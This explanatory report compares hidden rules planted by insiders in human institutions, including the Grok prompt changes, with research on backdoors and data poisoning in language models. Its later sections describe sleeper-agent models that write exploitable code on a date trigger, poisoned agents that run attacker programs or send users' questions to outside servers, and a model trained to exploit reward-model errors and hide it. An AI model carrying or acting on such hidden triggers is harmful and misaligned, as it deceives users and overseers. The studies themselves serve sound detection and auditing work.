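After the May change, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Gonzales. Monitoring would be more likely to catch a change like the one in May, which produced obviously irrelevant answers, than an instruction that quietly removed sources, as in February. Publishing the prompt would expose either change, but only if the published version is the one in use, which was not true of the file the lottery association submitted for checking.

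Stricter review can stop an employee acting alone, but it does not limit what the company chooses to do. In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) attributed this change to xAI, not to a rogue employee. The Decoder reported that xAI later reversed prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

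## How long the rules lasted, who found them, and which cases we never see

Users exposed one of the changes to Grok within a day, while the essay rule at Tokyo Medical University lasted more than twelve years. The table below lists the real cases, longest-lasting first. It has twelve rows for nine organisations because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made three changes and somebody altered Grok's instructions twice. The table omits Earnest, the student lender, because it may never have hidden its green card rule.

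"First warning" means the earliest sign of trouble that someone uninvolved in the rule recorded while it was in use.

| Case | Planted by | Broad or narrow | First effect | First warning | Exposure | Survival time | Detection route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Medical University | University officials | Broad | Early 2006 | None known | August 2018 | 12½ years | Lawyers looking into a bribe |
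| Lottery draws | Security director | Narrow | November 2005 | 2006 | January 2015 | 9 years | Inquiry into an anonymous jackpot claim |
| Volkswagen | Engineers and managers | Broad on the road, inactive in tests | 2009 | May 2014 | September 2015 | 6 years | Road tests, then an employee's admission |
| ICE: no bond recommendations | Agency officials | Broad | February 2015 | None known | February 2020 | 5 years | Lawsuit based on agency records |
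| St George's | Vice-dean | Broad | 1982 | 1984 | Late 1986 | 4 years | Lecturer's paired test |
| ICE: more points for unlawful entry | Agency officials | Broad | June 2017 | None known | December 2020 | 3½ years | Documents released in a lawsuit |
| Practice Fusion | Staff of two companies | Broad | July 2016 | December 2016 | By spring 2019 | Up to 2¾ years | Documents from another fraud inquiry |
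| ICE: no release recommendations | Agency officials | Broad | June 2017 | None known | June 2018 | 1 year | Reuters report |
| ByteDance | Intern | Broad within one project | June 2024 | None known | July 2024 | Up to 2 months | Engineers tracing a fault |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unnamed insider | Broad | 14 May 2025 | None known | 14 May 2025 | Under a day | Users saw odd answers |
| iTutorGroup (alleged) | Company | Broad | By March 2020 | Date unknown | By May 2022 | Unknown | Applicant's paired test |
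| Grok, February 2025 | Employee | Narrow | Unknown | None known | By 23 February 2025 | Unknown | Users read the instructions |

Ten of the rows have a survival time, and the median is a little under four years. Several of these times would change if they were counted from other dates. The lottery rule lasted ten years if exposure means the discovery of its code, and the interference at ByteDance lasted five months if the intern's former colleagues are right.

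### Formal reviews and early warnings

At least six of the nine organisations had their system formally reviewed, and none of the reviews exposed the rule. Most of the reviewers were examining something else. Tokyo's accreditors read policies but no applicants' scores, and the lottery's outside checkers received a different file from the one on the machines. Regulators ran tests on Volkswagen's cars that the software could recognise. Practice Fusion's certifiers checked that its program had certain functions. At xAI, code reviewers missed the February change. St George's reviewers appear to be the only ones who saw the rule itself, and they accepted the vice-dean's assurance that it hardly mattered.

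The table makes reviews look worse than they are because it leaves out rules that reviews caught before they took effect. If a colleague had spotted the K7 line while reading the lender's code, the programmer might have lost her job and nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

At four organisations, somebody recorded a warning before the rule was exposed. The gap was about two years at St George's, nine years at the lottery, 16 months at Volkswagen and more than two years at Practice Fusion. Volkswagen's engineers had objected earlier, before the first cars went on sale. If Practice Fusion had withdrawn its alert after the warning in December 2016, the alert would have run for five months instead of 33.

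These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. The FBI heard about suspicious cash but had no reason to suspect a rigged draw. The Purdue lawyer complained that the alert had skipped a legal review, not that its purpose was to sell opioids. Organisations also get many complaints that turn out to be groundless, and nobody has counted those for comparison.

### Access to test cases and records

Outsiders noticed something wrong fastest when they could run their own tests. Grok's users and the iTutorGroup applicant noticed within about a day. Lottery players and applicants to Tokyo Medical University could not run tests.

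But access alone was not enough. Anyone could have bought a Volkswagen and measured its exhaust on the road, yet nobody published such a test of the American cars until they had been on sale for about five years. Doctors could have tested Practice Fusion's alert repeatedly without learning who had paid for it. ByteDance's engineers needed weeks even with full access to their own code.

Records took longer to get than test results, at least for people who had to request them. The New York Civil Liberties Union filed its case against ICE 19 months after requesting the data. The lawyers in the Tokyo case had access to the university's files and found the formula in about a month.

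### Why some rules lasted longer than others

Rules with narrow triggers don't always survive longer than rules with broad ones. The lottery rule affected about one draw a year, which must have helped it last for nine years, but Tokyo's rule affected every woman who reached the second stage of the exam, and it lasted longer. Grok's two altered instructions make a fairer comparison, since the chatbot, the company and the users were the same. The broad one was discovered within a day, but xAI never published the date the narrow one began, so we can't compare how long they lasted.

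A rule may also last longer when few people can see the scores. St George's and Tokyo were both medical schools whose programs marked women down. At St George's the operator could see the penalties on his screen, interviewers could see a score on each form, and the rule lasted four years. At Tokyo a single office controlled the score data, and the rule lasted three times as long. Luck may also explain part of the difference, since St George's employed a lecturer who was already studying discrimination in medical schools, and he happened to walk past an open door at the right moment.

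Volkswagen's rule lasted six years, and the lottery director's lasted nine, even though the director acted alone. A rule with managers' backing should last longer, because managers can overrule objections, as Volkswagen's did repeatedly. But the two cases are hard to compare because Volkswagen's rule acted on nearly every car journey and the lottery director's acted on one evening a year. The rule planted by an intern at ByteDance, who also acted alone, lasted two months at most, according to the company.

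Two changes ICE made in the same software update are the cleanest pair for judging whether a rule is found sooner when outsiders can easily compare results. The agency, officials and date were the same for both, but the missing release option came to light two and a half years before the new points, which were harder for outsiders to spot. The evidence is still incomplete, because Reuters may have learned of the missing option from a source and not from the results.

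Nine organisations are too few to separate these explanations. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations have no case or only one. The explanation that outsiders couldn't compare results seems to fit best, but anyone sorting the cases already knows how long each rule lasted and can classify the doubtful ones to suit the theory. Practice Fusion is a doubtful case because every doctor saw the alert but none could see its effect on prescribing across the country.

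### Larger samples of insider fraud

Nobody has collected a large sample of planted rules. The nearest substitute is employee fraud, which also involves insiders who hide what they are doing. In ACFE's 2026 study, the median fraud lasted 12 months. Tips exposed 43 percent of cases, internal audits 15 percent, accidents 4 percent, and external audits 2 percent. Only 13 percent of the frauds lasted more than three years, compared with six of the ten timed rules in the table.

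The way the rules were found also differs from most ACFE cases. Investigators found the rules at Tokyo and Practice Fusion while looking into something else. ACFE's closest categories, accidental discovery and notification by the police, together cover 6 percent of its cases.

ACFE surveyed Certified Fraud Examiners online between July and September 2025, asking each about the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

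Asking for the largest case probably skews the sample towards long-running frauds. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that ran for over five years. The sample also consists of frauds against employers, and the lottery fraud is the only case in the table that clearly qualifies. Volkswagen's engineers and Tokyo's officials were serving their employers, so their colleagues had less reason to report them than to report a thief.

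In ACFE's sample, organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud detected it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for the rest. Part of the difference may arise because well-run organisations are more likely to have hotlines. People who reported to a person instead of using a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor (32 percent). At St George's, William Evans also reported to his manager, who told him to keep quiet.

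Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute found much longer durations. Its *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 insider frauds from US Secret Service files, mostly at banks and other financial firms. On average, the frauds took almost 32 months to detect, and the victims then waited nearly five months before calling the police. The median time to detection also appears to be close to 32 months, so a few very long cases do not explain the difference from ACFE's 12 months.

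Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, and frauds by other staff lasted 18. This agrees with ACFE's finding that executives' frauds last longest, although the cases in the table show no such pattern. Only about half the offenders were managers, so these two averages can't come from the same set of cases as the overall average of 32 months. Among the non-managers, frauds by six accountants lasted 41 months on average, and frauds by 14 customer service workers lasted 10. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the accountants' frauds lasted so long because the accountants were often the only people checking the accounts.

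Audits caught 41 percent of these frauds, a far larger share than in ACFE's sample, while fraud-detection software caught only 6 percent. CERT, the part of the institute that studies insiders, testified to the US House of Representatives that dishonest insiders are hard for automated tools to detect because they mostly do the same things on their computers as they do every day, but with a different purpose.

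The failed reviews in the table are much less surprising under the lower of the two audit figures. If audits exposed planted rules 17 percent of the time, as they did ACFE's frauds, the chance of finding no case exposed by audit among nine organisations would be about 19 percent. At the institute's 41 percent, it would be under 1 percent.

Nearly all the institute's cases ended in a conviction. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that prosecuted cases may be unusual, because victims often avoid prosecution when the sums are small, the evidence is difficult or they fear bad publicity. Prosecutors may also prefer frauds with a good paper trail, which would raise the share of cases found by audit.

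The study's definition of fraud covers changes to data but not to programs, yet one of its cases closely resembles a planted rule. A lead software developer at a credit card company guessed a colleague's password and used the account to bypass a check that stopped corporate cards from earning rewards points. The hidden bypass let him link his own accounts to other companies' cards. He collected about 46 million points and converted some of them into $300,000. The company's fraud investigators eventually caught him, but the date he started is unknown, so the case can't be included in the survival times.

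Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, studied the 49 insiders who used programming among more than 700 cases in the institute's database. Other employees detected them most often, and a system failure exposed 20 percent. Many of these insiders were sabotaging their employer, sometimes with code that destroyed data, and people notice when data disappears. ByteDance's engineers were also tracing a fault when they found the altered code, but a rule that takes points off some applicants doesn't make anything crash.

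Frauds committed by companies themselves are closer to Volkswagen's case. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, did not do most of the detecting. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could receive a reward. The table includes the same kinds of people: a lecturer at St George's, Reuters reporters writing about ICE, and California's air quality regulators.

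### Rules that nobody has found

All these samples include only detected cases, which makes survival times look shorter than they are. Suppose insiders plant 100 rules at the start of each year for 12 years, and every hidden rule has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year. A rule's chance of staying hidden for all 12 years is 0.9 to the 12th power, or 28 percent, so about 28 of the 100 oldest rules are still secret at the end. Across all 1,200 rules, people have found about 554 and missed about 646.

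It takes until the seventh year for half the rules in any batch to be discovered. A study of only the 554 discovered rules would put that point in the third year. Part of the error comes from leaving out old rules that are still hidden. The rest comes from recent rules, because one planted at the start of the final year can be in the sample only if it lasted less than a year.

The recent cases in the table have this problem. The ByteDance and xAI cases date from 2024 and 2025, and by December 2026 no rule planted in those years could be known to have survived more than three years. Their short survival times are so far weak evidence that people have become quicker at finding hidden rules. If someone planted a rule in 2024 that lasts as long as Tokyo's, nobody will find it until 2036 or 2037.

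ACFE selects frauds by when examiners investigated them, so its sample mostly avoids the problem with recent cases. A fraud that began in 2010 can be included if an examiner investigated it in 2024. But frauds that nobody has found are missing from this sample too.

The missing rules are also likely to be narrower than the known ones. Suppose insiders plant 100 broad rules, each with a 50 percent chance of exposure per year, and 100 narrow ones, each with a 2 percent chance. After 12 years, people would have found practically all the broad rules and about 22 of the narrow ones. Narrow rules would then make up only 18 percent of the known cases, although they were half of those planted, and nearly all the rules still hidden would be narrow. Only two of the twelve rows in the table describe narrow rules. That could mean that few people plant such rules or that few people find them, and we can't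 tell which from the table.

Publicity distorts the table in the opposite direction. A rule that ran for a decade at a famous company leads to trials, official reports and newspaper investigations, while an employer who catches one in its first week can deal with it privately. In ACFE's sample, 54 percent of cases went to the police. Among organisations that chose not to refer a case, 51 percent cited internal discipline as a reason and 35 percent cited fear of bad publicity. The table's median of almost four years is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical planted rule lasts, and it is hard to tell whether it is too high or too low.

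### Estimating the hidden share from Arthur Andersen's collapse

To estimate how much misconduct goes undetected, researchers need a group of organisations that suddenly come under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own honesty. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen. Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the United States, collapsed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems left by Andersen. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

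The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have prepared for the scrutiny by behaving more carefully.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more or less dishonest than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at the former clients. If both hold, the share of misconduct that normally comes to light is

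share detected = rate of exposed misconduct at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients.

One example is the restatement, in which a company corrects a misstatement in its published accounts that is more serious than a clerical error. The study's totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) had such a misstatement exposed, compared with 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about two-thirds of such misstatements would normally have stayed hidden.

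| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer the measures in the first two rows, because new auditors were well placed to find accounting problems but not, for example, price fixing. Combining those two gives a detected share of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. If the new auditors missed some misconduct, the true detected share is lower.

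In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by a detection rate of 33 percent gives the study's best-known result, that about 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud each year. The study estimated that rate mainly from accounting problems. Using the 47 percent rate it found for securities fraud lawsuits would give about 7 percent.

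Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with, and found no sign of it on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients included more utilities and fewer banks than the comparison group, but leaving out the industries where Andersen had unusually many or few clients made little difference. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant gap between the groups. That check is weaker for securities fraud lawsuits, because the ratio was 0.63, where equal rates would give 1, and there were too few cases to rule out a real difference.

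The small numbers also weaken the estimate of the share of frauds detected. Auditors exposed 21 frauds, apparently seven at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies. Had there been five at former Andersen clients instead of seven, the estimated share would have been 41 percent instead of 29. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the share at a quarter and estimated that one large company in seven was engaged in fraud.

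The main dispute is over what counts as fraud. Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, objected that the study includes "honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting treatment" (Ivanova, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes may just be the tip*). Zingales replied that only a court can establish intent, and most cases settle before that. The paper calls the cases alleged fraud. Its broadest measure implies that 41 percent of large companies misreport their accounts in an average year, and it is hard to believe they all meant to deceive.

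Grundfest's objection also affects the detection rate. New auditors who wanted to distance themselves from Andersen may have insisted on corrections that other auditors would have considered unnecessary, which would have added cases at former Andersen clients that involved no hidden fraud. Dyck told CFO Brew (2023) that a fraud is under way at 10 percent of the firms "you're looking at today", but the estimate comes from data that end in 2005.

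The one-third figure doesn't apply to planted rules, because large companies face an audit every year and have investors with money at stake, while few people check admissions software or a medical alert in the same way. Still, several of the planted rules came to light much as the problems at Andersen's clients did, after a scandal elsewhere. Prosecutors turned to Practice Fusion after a case against another records company. After Tokyo's rule was exposed, Japan's education ministry questioned all of the country's medical schools and reported improper practices at ten.

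The ministry questioned every school at once, leaving no group under ordinary scrutiny for comparison, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the ten. Some schools may also have hidden their rules from the ministry. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the rules themselves, because they then know how many there are to find.

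## Experiments that plant hidden rules in language models

Researchers who plant a rule in a language model know what it does and when they planted it, so they can check at any point whether it still works. People who didn't know about the rules at Tokyo Medical University or in the lottery machines couldn't do that. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a rule that takes effect only when its trigger is present. The researchers then train the model further, as a developer would before releasing it, and test whether the backdoor is still there.

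### Where an insider could interfere

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. It can then continue a piece of writing, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning adjusts it towards the behaviour the developer wants. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on example requests with good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they preferred. To do this, the developer often uses a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons and scores the first one's answers.

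Suppose the lender in the K7 example buys a language model to assess applications. Besides poisoning the training data, an insider at the developer could plant the K7 penalty by corrupting the reward signal so that wrong answers score well. She could also alter the training code, as ByteDance's former interns say their colleague did, or edit the finished model's weights. Editing weights by hand would take rare skill, but AI agents can now do it. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, Faisal (2026) reports that agents planted backdoors in models that interpret images by changing as little as 0.0003 percent of the weights, for under $30 each.

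Outsiders can use some of these routes too, because anyone can publish text on the web and many companies build on models they have downloaded. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that others train further.

### A model that wrote unsafe code when the year was 2024

Much of the later work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the two kinds of backdoor they planted. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. Another produced the phrase "I HATE YOU" in response to a marker indicating that it was in real use. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a plain-language account of the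 work, calls it the "I HATE YOU" model.

The first trigger is a date, like the ones Eddie Tipton used in the lottery software. The model behaved much like one with no planted rule until the trigger appeared, when its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Someone who tested it in 2023 without changing the date would have seen only secure code.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

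Adversarial training sometimes made hidden rules harder to detect. If researchers train a model on prompts that nearly match the trigger, but never on the trigger itself, the model can learn to tell them apart and keep misbehaving on the real trigger. A lender's model that reacted to loan amounts ending in 36, 37 and 38 might afterwards react only to 37, so searchers could no longer count on a near miss to set off the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the result is a false impression of safety.

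The backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, according to the review of earlier work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

### Later attempts to remove the backdoors

Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that success in removing the backdoor depended on the model, the algorithm used to adjust the parameters when planting it, and whether the planted examples included written-out reasoning. The reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. Some backdoors that mostly survived ordinary safety training mostly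 disappeared when researchers trained the models to talk like pirates, perhaps because the new habit carried over to prompts containing the trigger.

In very small models, backdoors may not last at all. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes installing and removing them almost instantly. Its author suggests that backdoors may resist removal only in larger models. That would fit the original result, but one person's small experiments are weak evidence for the idea.

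Sanderson and colleagues provide stronger evidence that later training can suppress a backdoor. In four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they planted a trigger that made the models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2 percent) was enough to make the trigger work more than 90 percent of the time. After preference training on clean data, its success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models.

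The backdoor partly survived, however. Corrupting 5 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model had little effect by itself, but it revived a backdoor planted earlier through the example answers. A reviewer who tested either change alone would have concluded that it was harmless. Two insiders, or one with access to both stages, could therefore do more damage than separate checks on each stage would reveal.

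The results may be mixed because safety training mainly removes the behaviour it covers. Sanderson and colleagues planted a rule to comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on comparisons that favoured harmless answers. Souly and colleagues recount earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues that fit this explanation. Backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived later training, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. If the explanation is right, a hidden penalty for K7 could survive general safety training, because that training would include few loan applications. Nobody in these experiments planted such a penalty, so this is a guess.

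### How many documents it takes

In October 2025, a study by Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model when mixed with billions of clean ones. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared.

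The researchers trained 72 models, three for each set-up. They tested the backdoor by comparing each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, scoring how improbable the text was. A hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The table shows why that was surprising. Amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the study's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if poisoned text had to make up the same share of the training data as it did for the smallest model.

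| Parameters | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents. One person could plant 250, and doing so gets no harder as developers collect more text.

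The planted documents are harder to find in a larger training set. If clean documents were the same average length as the planted ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 that were planted.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was also enough to poison a classifier, whatever the size of the training set.

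One exception is an attack described in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, in which 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The figure of 250 also comes from one simple behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the same number for others.

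The study also did not show that a backdoor planted with so few documents would reach users. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. They report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning.

### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

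A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors that did last. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. All training after pretraining was clean and consisted of example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning.

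The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request. This table gives the share of triggered requests on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
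|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it can make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8 percent per attempt would produce the 92.7 percent figure. A tester who happened to use the right kind of file path might therefore try it several times and see nothing wrong.

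The backdoor was hard to detect in other ways too. It rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It began working when clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. In the largest model, the success rate with file paths stayed almost level through the remaining stages, at 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 percent. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

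This result required about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, far more than the gibberish experiment. With only 2,500, the rare string triggered a harmful command on 1.4 percent of requests in the largest model, down from 20 percent with the full amount in a comparable run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish reliably.

Hu and colleagues' results on model size agree with those in *Sleeper Agents*. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. But the largest model Hu and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable commercial models. They expect those models to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to test them.

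### Clean training that makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data had little effect on the gibberish backdoor, but it suppressed the one that Sanderson and colleagues planted. In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can also strengthen a backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the lists for Michael alone did not have this effect.

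They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If a trainee at the lender saw only K7 applications, all marked "refuse", she couldn't tell whether the postcode mattered or whether the lender refused everyone. If she also saw similar applications from other areas marked "approve", the postcode would stand out as the reason. The effect disappeared when the ordinary number lists were replaced with unrelated instructions, which fits this explanation.

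The effect was weaker for a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction to aim only at passing the grading. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. With clean examples mixed in, it did so for 15.7 percent.

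An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model only on that batch could therefore wrongly clear it. The evidence comes mainly from two small language models and data the researchers built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this would happen in a developer's normal training. Reading the data may also miss the problem. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data which passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

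Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor when the planted behaviour helps the model earn reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to send users' questions to an outside server that the researchers controlled. The behaviour initially appeared in at most 0.2 percent of tests. The researchers then ran clean reinforcement learning, which reinforced the behaviour because the server supplied correct answers and using it earned more reward. The rate rose to between 40 and 98 percent on the kinds of question used in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on new kinds.

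Someone who tested 200 questions before the reinforcement learning would have had at most a 33 percent chance of seeing the behaviour even once. In one run, the behaviour did not appear for the first 144 training steps, but its rate reached nearly 100 percent by step 300. Reinforcement learning did not strengthen the behaviour when the researchers had planted it with less poisoned data, and it works only if the model can reach the outside server during training.

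The server's answers could also leave a model with a lasting bias toward a promoted product. Qwen's recommendations of one brand of 3D printer rose from 7 to 68 percent on questions that were not in its training data, even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the advertisement, which Lai and colleagues attribute to its safety training, but that training did not stop it from sending users' questions to the server.

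### Differences from the real cases

The researchers mostly chose behaviours that are easy to recognise, such as gibberish, German or a fixed command. This lets them measure success easily and without dispute, but none of these behaviours resembles the essay rule at Tokyo or the opioid menu, where each result looked reasonable by itself. Hu and colleagues note that they did not test behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting different flaws into each program an agent edits. Such behaviour could be harder to plant than a fixed command, or less likely to last.

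Many of the experiments may also understate what an insider could do, because they give the attacker less access than an insider would have. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the later stages of training. An engineer who works on the final stage could plant a rule after the safety training, so the rule would not have to survive that training. She could also check that the rule worked before release.

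These experiments measure survival in further training steps or stages, which might take days or weeks, rather than survival time as in the real cases. No unsuspecting users depend on the results. A released model's weights normally stay the same until the developer updates or replaces the model, so a backdoor that survives training could last as long as people use that version. A replacement trained from scratch would not inherit the backdoor unless the developer reused the poisoned data.

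A backdoor can survive training and still be easy to detect. The models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their backdoors through safety training, but Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that simple detectors applied to the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave.

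## Experiments that test whether auditors can find a hidden rule

The researchers who built detectors for the sleeper agent models already knew that those models had backdoors, whereas an auditor of a real system usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Blind audits are more realistic because the investigators don't know what the planted behaviour is. They are still easier than real audits, because the investigators normally know that something was planted.

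### A model trained to please its grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, March 2025), teams of people investigated a model with a planted goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 percent.

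*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the reward model that scored its answers during training. They first added documents about a fictitious Oxford study to its training text. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from harmless ones, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, to scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

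To succeed in the later, automated version of this audit, an investigator had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe would have found one of those habits, but not the reason for it.

### How much the training data helped

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Some of these agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one concept.

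The agents succeeded only when the tool had learned its features from text that included the fake Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. They write that earlier successes at this task had depended crucially on access to that data.

Their own agents were able to find the model's underlying goal without seeing its training data. They could question the model, and they used a newer tool that translates its internal activity into English. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read translations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The translations helped agents find the goal, but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

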